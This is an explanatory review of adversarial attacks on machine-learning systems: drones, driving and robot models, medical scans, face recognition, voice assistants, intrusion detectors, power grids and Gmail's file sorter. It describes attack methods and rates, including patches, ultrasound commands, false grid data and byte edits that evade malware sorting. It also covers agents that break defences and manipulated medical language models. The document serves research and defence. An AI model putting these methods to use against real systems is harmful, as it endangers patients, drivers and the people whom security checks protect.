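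When the attacker had access to the tracking network, the attack brought the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, every time. For safety, the researchers carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size. A pattern designed to keep working as the drone got closer brought it within half a metre in every trial against both networks they tried.

They also flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the drones' software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. Two lighter models, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, follow at about 2 m and crashed in six and eight flights respectively.

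Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a standing person. In tests on recorded video, patterns of that kind succeeded 33.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.0% for umbrellas carrying an ordinary photograph of the tracked person. Optimising the pattern may therefore have contributed little to its success on the commercial drones, and a plain photograph might work as well.

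Light can also mislead the downward-facing camera that some drones use to hold their position. Projected light or a laser creates features on the ground that seem to stay still, and the drone drifts. The attack works best indoors or at low altitude. Airliners are much less exposed to such patterns because their automatic landings normally rely on radio guidance. An aircraft that found the runway by camera would be more exposed.

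### Models that go straight from pictures to actions

Most of the attacks so far target software with separate stages for recognition, prediction and planning. Newer driving models often plan a path directly from camera pictures. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs the arm's next movement. These designs have fewer intermediate results for engineers to check.

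*Off the Rails* (2026) added adversarial patches to recordings of real drives. With the patches, the planner DiffusionDrive came unsafely close to a collision in 22.8% of cases across the recordings, up from 4.9%. On one recording, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four planners tested. But a patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of them without changing its collision rate, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean more collisions. The adversarial patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that they come from only about a dozen scenes.

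A recording also can't show what happens after the car turns the wrong way. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on driving models that reason in words, using a closed loop in which each action changes the model's next input. Successful attacks added only three or four collisions. Some models drove off the road so often without an attack that the attack's effect was hard to measure, and attacks sometimes replaced one failure with another.

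The results for robot arms are stronger. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the start of a task and then places one fixed patch in the robot's view. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards abrupt changes of direction. In simulation, tasks lasted up to 520 steps and the attacker saw only 40 frames before placing the patch. The robot then failed 72% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of task. The attacker used information from inside the model but could not change it. The researchers report that the attack also greatly reduced task success on real robots.

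Without access to the model, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) succeeded 86.0% of the time with simulated patches and 79.3% with what the paper calls physical patches. Robots sometimes fail without an attack, and the same measure gave 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. An earlier attack reached 42.3% and 39.3%, close to the rate for the ordinary patch. In a separate demonstration on a real arm, holding a printed patch in front of the camera made the arm move to a position the attacker chose and stop there. The arm resumed its task when the patch was removed, and the effect was repeatable.

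*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) likewise reports that a real robot failed every run with a patch made without access to its model, though this was a demonstration without a measured rate. It also explains that patches transfer less well in the real world because real scenes have more clutter, blur and distortion than simulated ones. Even so, attacks are becoming easier to reuse. With the method in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), an attacker can choose a new target by moving the same patch to another object instead of computing a new one.

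### What sensor fusion prevents

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, typically cameras, LiDAR and radar, makes many of these attacks harder. Stickers that fool a camera don't change the shape that LiDAR measures, and a pedestrian missing from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that cars relying on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, give up this protection. Fusion also makes much of the published evidence hard to apply to real vehicles. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against fused sensors.

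How much fusion helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the LiDAR reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause needless braking. The reverse is true if the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle. No rule for combining two sensors makes both attacks hard. The mirror attack exploits this by making the LiDAR report a plausible object that the camera doesn't detect, so the car has to rely on one sensor over the other.

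An attacker who knows that a system combines data from several sensors can design an attack with that in mind. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that camera and LiDAR both missed, and a 2024 attack that used a single object against camera, LiDAR and radar together. In another case, false LiDAR points alone defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. The attackers placed the points where the LiDAR data would dominate the combined result.

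In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into the camera images and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data of 400 recorded street scenes. The model that fused the two sensors' data accepted the fake object in 85.5% of attacks. This shows that fusion can fail when the fakes are consistent across sensors. But Khan edited the data instead of building a projector and laser to produce the fakes, so the result doesn't show that someone at the roadside could line up both in a moving car's sensors.

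Sensor fusion adds its own weakness because the sensors' data must match in time. In an attack called DejaVu, also described in *Safety in Embodied AI*, delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame, without faking or hiding anything, reduced a standard object-detection score by 88.5%.

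## What is at stake in medicine, identity checks, speech and infrastructure?

A car or drone acts on its neural network's output within a fraction of a second, but a diagnosis, a face match or a network alarm usually passes through a person or another system before it hurts anyone. An attacker who wants to confuse a car also has to get something in front of its sensors, whereas an attacker at a clinic that files insurance claims already supplies the input as part of the clinic's normal work.

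### Why someone would attack medical AI

US insurers process billions of medical claims a year. Whether they pay depends heavily on the diagnosis and procedure codes that doctors and hospitals submit, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to catch fraud. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that many providers already choose codes to get the outcome they want. Some upcode, which means billing for a costlier service than the one they provided. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination, and to bill instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, which the patients do have.

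Images could become the next target, since insurers have begun to ask for them as proof. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier classifies it as malignant. A dishonest clinic could send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, but the insurer could detect the swap by comparing it with the patient's earlier photographs, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An invisible change to the patient's own photograph would pass that check and probably a human audit too, especially if doctors would disagree about the mole. This is one of the few cases in which an attacker needs the tiny changes that most research on defences assumes.

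Drug companies, insurers and doctors may also have reasons to cheat. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures smaller tumours. An insurer could make an eye with mild disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid could add phrases to the record that get the prescription past a risk algorithm. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) replied that such tricks resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the group's recommendations might do more harm than good. If the risk algorithm is wrong about the opioid patient, a defence that stops the doctor's workaround would keep the patient from getting the drug they need.

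In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Clinics may not have needed to compute a perturbation as long as they could get a claim paid by choosing different codes. The group mainly proposed that each device store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every image it takes, so that an investigator can later tell whether someone altered the file. A hash can't reveal a trick used before the image is taken, such as putting a patch on the lens or holding the camera at an angle that the classifier misreads.

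### Attacks on scans and heart traces

Medical images are in some ways easier to attack than road signs, because clinics take them from standard positions with standard exposure, and an attacker who edits the file doesn't need a change that still works when photographed. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on leading published systems, to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer. The table gives their accuracy.

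| Input | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transfer attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer attack | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The transfer attacks used a substitute network with the same architecture as the target. A real attacker might have to guess that architecture, but the guess would often be easy because most successful medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few publicly available networks.

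An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time, and standard attacks add square steps to the trace that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, therefore smoothed the change by averaging it over neighbouring moments. Clinicians could tell the original from the altered trace 95% of the time with the standard attack but only 62% of the time with the smoothed one, where guessing would give 50%. The smoothed attack changed 74% of the diagnoses that the network had got right. On average, two specialists judged that 246.5 of 250 altered traces still showed the same class of rhythm as the original. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered and original traces the same labels in every case.

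The most dangerous of these errors is labeling atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, as normal. But the attacker has to alter the recording between the sensor and the network, and people who wear a heart monitor have little reason to falsify their own readings. Insurance claims and drug trials are more plausible targets.

### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In pathology, it typically turns a picture of tissue into a list of features, which a small classifier uses to name the tissue or the disease. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one faint noise pattern to change a picture's features as much as possible. They optimised it against a single model, UNI2-h, and then added it unchanged to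 new pictures of bowel tissue. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, about what random guessing among the nine tissue types would give. The pattern also reduced accuracy with models that were not used to compute it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. On pictures from a different collection, the drop was only about 20%.

Because the pattern is fixed, an attacker who tampered once with the software that delivers the images could affect every later patient without computing anything new. Products built on the same foundation model would also share the weakness, much like cars in a fleet that runs one network.

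Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, are vulnerable too. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the parts of a scan that have no diagnostic content, and designed the change to draw the model's attention there. They built the attack on four public image models and transferred it to six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. In one example, the attack made a model describe a brain scan with a possible tumour as healthy. The limit on the size of the change was 16/255, twice the usual one. Lowering it to 4/255 reduced the attack's score on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.74 to 0.43. The scores were generated by a language model, so they aren't rates of misdiagnosis. Adversarial training helps. The accuracy of the adversarially trained model in *SafeMed-R1* (2025) fell only from 91.47% to 84.45% under attack.

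A doctor who looks at the scan is the main safeguard against a wrong output leading to the wrong treatment. This safeguard is weaker when the error comes with a fluent explanation. The manipulated language models in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and such models can produce plausible reasons for wrong conclusions. Systems that diagnose without a clinician, the first of which US regulators approved in 2018, lack this safeguard entirely. Fraud committed only for money can also injure people. A Florida dermatologist, who used no adversarial examples, received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

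### Face recognition

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with the one stored for an enrolled person and accepts a match if the two are similar enough. Someone who wants to evade a watch list only has to lower that similarity, which researchers call dodging. An impostor has to resemble a particular person, which is usually harder. In both cases, attackers control what they wear or hold up, but not the camera or its software.

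The best-known attack, from 2016, used printed glasses frames to fool face recognition systems. Motherboard reported that one of the researchers, a white man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich, and that the frames fooled the commercial system Face++ 90% of the time.

Make-up is less conspicuous. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a system with two cameras recognised people in 47.57% of video frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with make-up designed for the attack. How well this hides someone depends on how many matching frames the system needs to raise an alarm. If one were enough and recognition in each frame were independent, a person wearing the designed make-up would have a 71% chance of being caught over 100 frames. Requiring several matches would favour the attacker. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that make-up attacks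 have proved difficult to transfer to real-world conditions.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey patch to be worn on the forehead. Their program designed it by adding blurry blobs one at a time and keeping whichever lowered the similarity score most. This took about 10,000 queries but no access to the network's internals. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace, the network that had supplied the scores, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which wasn't used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. FaceNet's higher rate is weak evidence that the design worked well, because in digital tests a piece of someone else's forehead already fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 6% for ArcFace. The group didn't test commercial systems,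 many of which limit queries. At the 20 a minute that Microsoft's free service allowed, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a commercial camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths with an adversarial pattern on the screen, and the camera failed to recognise them in up to 56% of trials. Older patches shown on the same phone prevented recognition in 24% to 28% of trials, and a blank or random screen didn't prevent it. Avoiding recognition in this way, known as dodging, is a threat when the camera is being used to find someone. At a locked door it only keeps the attacker outside, and the threat there is impersonation of someone who is allowed in.

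An attacker can try to impersonate someone by holding up a photograph of them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) lists photographs, masks and replayed videos as presentation attacks, separate from adversarial perturbations. To block these attacks, many systems begin with a liveness check, in which another network decides whether a real face is in front of the camera. A good photograph already matches the victim, so the attacker only has to fool the liveness check, which is a single yes-or-no decision.

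Cao and colleagues used coloured light to make a liveness network accept printed photographs. Their program searched for a colour that worked, using only the network's final decisions, and an ordinary smart bulb then lit the photograph in that colour. The photographs passed the liveness check more than 96% of the time and the complete system, which included an image-quality check and the face match, 88% of the time. A guard would notice someone holding up a brightly lit portrait, but the protection of an unattended door or a banking app depends on a second requirement, such as a PIN or a registered phone.

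### Hidden commands in speech

Anyone who can play a sound near a voice assistant can give it input, and a video or advertisement can reach many assistants at once. An attacker can hide a command in music or other speech, and might use it to make a purchase, open a smart lock or call an expensive number.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as any sentence they chose. Every attack succeeded, and each altered recording was more than 99.9% similar to the original. But they had full access to the model and gave it the sound file directly. The attack stopped working when a loudspeaker played the same recording into a microphone. Many digital attacks on images similarly fail when the altered image is photographed by a camera.

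Attackers can exploit a microphone to give a voice assistant commands that people cannot hear. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Guoming Zhang and colleagues transmitted ordinary voice commands on ultrasound. The microphone's electronics converted part of the signal back into audible frequencies, so assistants such as Siri and Alexa received a normal command. Retraining the speech network is a poor remedy because the recording already contains real speech when it reaches the network.

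The harm depends largely on what the voice assistant is allowed to do without confirmation. An unwanted purchase is easy to reverse, and a spoken reply may alert the owner. Unlocking a door or changing a setting in a moving car is more serious.

### Network intrusion detectors

An intrusion detection system monitors a network's traffic and alerts staff to signs of an attack. Anyone breaking into a hospital or a power company has a motive to evade it, but elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that attackers usually lack the means.

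They argue first that an outsider can't directly edit what the classifier receives. The attacker sends packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and the system turns them into features such as a connection's duration, the number of packets and the gaps between them. Only these features reach the classifier, and an outsider usually doesn't know which ones the system uses. An outsider also gets no response from the detector, whereas the sender of a malicious email can test a filter from an account behind it. An attacker with enough control to read the detector's output could find a way past it by trial and error, without gradients, and would already have beaten the network's security.

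The attacker also can't set every feature freely. A flag is either 0 or 1, and the victim's replies determine some features, such as the number of bytes coming back. Features restrict one another too, so the attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Changing a packet to adjust one feature often changes several others. The network must still deliver the altered packet, and the attack must still work. A wrong length in the header can get the packet discarded, and editing the text of a database attack can make it harmless.

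elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining helps. They gave the attacker full access to three classifiers, whose accuracy dropped sharply, and then retrained each classifier on newer data without any adversarial examples. Attacks computed from the previous day's model no longer did much harm, and accuracy recovered to more than 90%. This is weaker evidence than their other reasons. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, so the recovery may owe a lot to how much this particular traffic changed from one day to the next.

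Three published attacks come closer to being practical, but each has a drawback. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, which needs no knowledge of the detector but can make the traffic easier to detect. Another uses response times and processor load to infer the detector's behaviour, but these also vary for unrelated reasons. The third trains a substitute model and adjusts the duration, packet count and size of a botnet's connections, but it requires the attacker to have half of the target's training data.

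Defenders can restrict the attacker further by giving the classifier fewer input features. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy compared about 2,200 configurations and found that shallower networks with fewer features were generally harder to fool. One such network even outperformed deeper ones that had undergone adversarial training. This is consistent with how the fast gradient sign method works, because an attacker with 12 inputs instead of 123 has fewer small changes to add up. However, the smallest feature set made the classifier somewhat worse at detecting ordinary attacks.

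An undetected intrusion causes harm only if the intruder reaches something valuable, and other defences such as access controls and backups may limit the damage.

### Power grids and industrial control

Physical laws constrain how an attacker can alter a power grid's readings, much as correlated features constrain changes to network traffic. Suppose a substation receives 100 megawatts and sends out 60 and 40 on two lines. If an attacker changes the 60 to 80, the outgoing readings no longer add up to the incoming one. Changing the 100 to 120 fixes the sum, but then that reading no longer matches the meter at the other end of the incoming line.

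Grid operators use a mathematical version of this check. In its simplest form, the meter readings z depend on the grid's state x:

z = Hx + e

H describes how the grid's lines connect, and e is measurement error. Software finds the state x̂ that fits best and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂, is too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat it. The attacker picks any false shift c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The software then estimates the state as x̂ + c, and the mismatch becomes

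(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is unchanged, so there is no alarm. Although the estimator in this attack is not a machine-learning model, a neural network monitoring the same meters would also receive readings that obey the laws of physics. Physical consistency therefore limits the attacker to certain combinations of changes but does not prevent an attack. The attacker has to know the grid's layout and control every meter that the shift affects.

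In a factory, too, a forged level reading for a tank has to agree with the flow meters on its pipes, unless the attacker can forge those as well or replay a consistent set of old readings. An attacker with that much access, perhaps a hostile state or an extortionist, might simply send harmful commands to the equipment and use false readings mainly to keep the operators from noticing. Relays that disconnect an overloaded line and valves that release excess pressure can still prevent the worst damage if they don't depend on the forged data.

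The table compares the fields by what a typical attacker can reach and what a successful attack could do.

| Field | Attacker access | Freedom to change the input | Human review | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images and heart traces | High for clinics, insurers and trial sponsors; low for outsiders | High, if the image still looks like the same patient's | Usually a doctor; little in automated claims or screening | Mostly money; at worst wrong or missed treatment |
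| Face recognition | High: anyone can stand in front of the camera | Moderate: clothing, make-up, screens, photographs and light | Guards at some sites; none at unattended doors or in apps | Theft and intrusion; depends on what the check protects |
| Speech | High: anyone who can play a sound nearby | High in a file; lower through a loudspeaker | The owner, if present and listening | Usually low; higher for locks and vehicles |
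| Network intrusion detection | Packets only; no view of features or output | Low: features depend on one another and the attack must still work | Security staff, but only if an alarm sounds | Indirect; depends on what the intruder reaches |
| Power grids and industrial control | Low: requires a break-in and control of many sensors | Low: readings must agree with physics and with each other | Operators, who may see the same false readings | Very high: blackouts, explosions, deaths |

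## Do attacks on a network work against the deployed product, and have they caused harm?

A product surrounds its network with other software, which may discard a wrong answer, override it using other data, or act on it immediately. A successful attack on the network alone is therefore weak evidence about the product. Researchers mostly study the network alone because manufacturers rarely give them access to the rest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real system.

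Two later studies tested attacks on real products. Most attacks on road signs failed against cars, but the way Google had arranged Gmail's malware filter gave attackers an easier target than the malware scanners themselves.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested altered signs on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. These cars read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

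The team chose three published attacks that make a network overlook a sign, including the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. All three had used printed signs to fool models they weren't built on. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. It computed each attack separately on two public object detectors, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

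The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. One of them had a published success rate of only 18.9% on public models, so those results were a poor guide to which product would fail. The low average also understates the risk to people who drive that car, because an attacker can rent one, as researchers do, and find out which sticker works before putting it on a real sign.

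The team ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three runs in about 30% of such tests. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence than any three alone. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

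Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may explain many of the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Such cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have driven past it. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops it within three seconds.

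With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

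A car approaching a sign from 50 metres away at 30 mph has a little under four seconds to detect it, or about 20 checks if it can register a sign every fifth of a second. An attack that succeeds on 90% of checks hides the sign for the whole approach in only about 12% of passes, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A fake sign that fools the network on only 10% of checks gets into the car's memory in about 88% of passes.

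Most papers report an average over many frames or distances, which misses this difference. Wang and colleagues recalculated some of these results with a similar formula. One attack had hidden a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average when the attacker had full access to the model. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. Another group had published one attack for hiding signs and one for planting them. Hiding worked about three times as well by the usual measure, but with memory included, its estimated success was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for planting.

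This gap is smaller than the formulas predict if the moments aren't independent. Two frames taken a fifth of a second apart look similar, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. That makes hiding easier and planting harder than the formulas predict.

Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that failed had it. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public detectors on which the team computed its attacks. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor", and they can't determine the cause without access to the manufacturers' software. On the four cars, they tried only attacks that hide a sign, so their prediction that fake signs would work better still needs a road test.

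If the prediction is right, memory reduces missed signs but increases false ones. For a stop sign that is usually a good tradeoff, because stopping needlessly at an empty junction does less damage than driving through an occupied one. The tradeoff is worse on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

### The file sorter in Gmail

Running every malware scanner on every email attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail scans them in stages. A quick check looks for known malware. Other software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. Magika, a small neural network, does part of this sorting by reading just 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

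In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, which identifies file types, rather than the malware scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never receive it. Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail used the same ones, so the researchers could make a white-box attack on a commercial product. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, across seven common file types, without damaging the files.

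With Google's permission, the team also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to its own account, and it arrived. The file had to get past several checks besides Magika, and the altered version would not open normally on every computer. The 90% success rate therefore applies only to Magika. The study shows that an attack on Gmail as a whole was possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The team then looked for a defence, assuming Google would keep the new weights secret. Retraining the same network from a different random start reduced the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could recover most of that success rate by training several copies of Magika and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Reading bytes from secret positions in the file also helped, until the attacker sent test files to work out roughly where those positions were. Adversarial training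 raised the number of bytes an attacker had to change, but protecting against 15-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

The defence now in production scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the network, each with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. This is a big improvement, but the earlier attacker, who needed only 13 bytes, had Gmail's actual weights rather than imitations. Someone who stole the new weights and the key would do much better. A criminal can also change thousands of bytes if the malware still runs, because nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and wanted to make the sorter strong enough that it would no longer be the easiest part of the filter to attack.

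Magika's developers had never claimed that it could withstand attacks, and had invited people to attack it. Google adopted it because it identified files more accurately, which let specialised scanners check 11% more of them. This clearly helped with ordinary files, but it also made the safety of some attachments depend on a network that had not been built for security. Engineers can make the same mistake in a vehicle. If one network detects rain and its output determines which obstacle detector runs, an attacker may be able to switch off the better detector by making the first network misclassify the weather. A safety review therefore has to include every network whose output can affect the critical ones.

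Several layers of defence help most when an attacker has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam. Its software looks for automated scripts, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then examines the post's content. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, and the check for scripts stops the rapid trial and error that many black-box attacks require. But in Gmail, an error in the sorting stage could cancel the protection of the next stage.

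### What attackers have done so far

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. In slides for a 2023 talk, they reported no evidence of any real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient-based attacks. But keyword searches would miss any incident whose victims never learned the cause.

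The group therefore asked a security company about phishing, in which criminals imitate a well-known website to steal passwords. The company's detector compares each page's appearance with that of the real sites, and employees check the pages it is unsure about, of which there were 9,174 in July 2022. The group went through about half of them, until it had 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector.

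The tricks were simple, and many pages used more than one. On 25 pages the criminals had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped something. Sixteen pages left out the name and 13 left out the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to keep software from reading the text in a picture, and none requires computing a gradient. The researchers can't rule out that someone computed a few of these changes, because the result may look the same as a change made by guesswork.

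The study's sample was also unavoidably limited to pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attack made the detector confidently accept a page, no employee checked that page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

A phishing page that fools the detector must also fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested 126 people on real pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. Leaving out a logo may get a page past the detector, but it can also make the page look wrong to the victim.

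These pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense. Such attacks are routine and cost people money. There is much less evidence for attacks computed from gradients or large numbers of queries, the kind most research focuses on.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined eight attacks on machine learning that others had presented as real or practical. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and not all involved adversarial examples. For each attack, they asked, among other things, whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal and whether anyone had acted with malice.

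| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Antivirus program | Researchers got malware past it and told the company |
| Spam filter | Researchers copied and evaded it; other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face recognition company | Its data and code were exposed online; no known attack followed |
| Patch worn on a hat | Academic experiment |
| Sound that fools a voice check | Academic experiment |
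| Copying a translation model | Academic experiment with one pair of languages |
| Copying of search results | Google accused Microsoft, which denied it |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed a face check and stole $77 million |

The tax fraud was the only case with both a criminal attacker and a known loss. The criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated videos, to make the faces respond as a live person would. The system accepted the criminals as the people in the photographs and let them submit false invoices. The attack required a convincing face rather than an invisible change to an image. Raff and colleagues point out that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss without any change to the network.

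The patch on the hat can stop software from recognising the wearer, but it may be of little use to a criminal because anyone who looks at the wearer will notice a strange printed sticker. The antivirus case is more worrying because anyone can buy such a program and study it at home for as long as they like. Raff and colleagues think that making the model itself more robust was one of the few workable remedies. Gmail was in a similar position when it used a network whose weights anyone could download.

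Later papers have mostly repeated these findings without adding new searches. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were very few cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote, relying on Apruzzese and colleagues, that nobody had concrete evidence of such an attack on an intrusion detector. None of these works reports a death or injury caused by an adversarial example.

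The lack of known cases is more reassuring for phishing than for cars, because the security company kept the doubtful pages and paid people to examine them. After a crash, an investigator would need the camera's recording and a reason to suspect the road sign, and the attacker might have removed the sticker by then. Without that evidence, the attack would look like an ordinary error by the car. Many companies also aren't looking for attacks. In surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues collected, developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. Still, attacks that regularly injured people would be hard to overlook for long, and a saboteur has easier methods, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out with their example of a fallen stop sign.

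### Cheaper expertise

Attackers may prefer simple tricks partly because computed attacks take skill and time. Apruzzese and colleagues used a 2021 contest to gauge how much. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could try as often as they liked, and each detector returned a score, which is more help than a real product usually gives.

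Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. One person working alone did it in 12 days with 608 queries. The winners, two security specialists, used 320 queries but finished on the last day of the six-week contest, partly because they had waited to see how their rivals did. Another team made 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little attention. Research papers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs. By that measure this team did worst, although it may have spent the least human effort.

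AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, could greatly reduce this effort. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how well agents break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences presented as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code. The gap suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Language models have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

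In a benchmark like this, the agent has the code of the defence it is attacking, as Nasr and colleagues did when they attacked Magika. Agents are likely to make the biggest difference in such cases. A company that publishes the weights of a network it also uses in a product can no longer assume that attackers lack the skill to exploit them.

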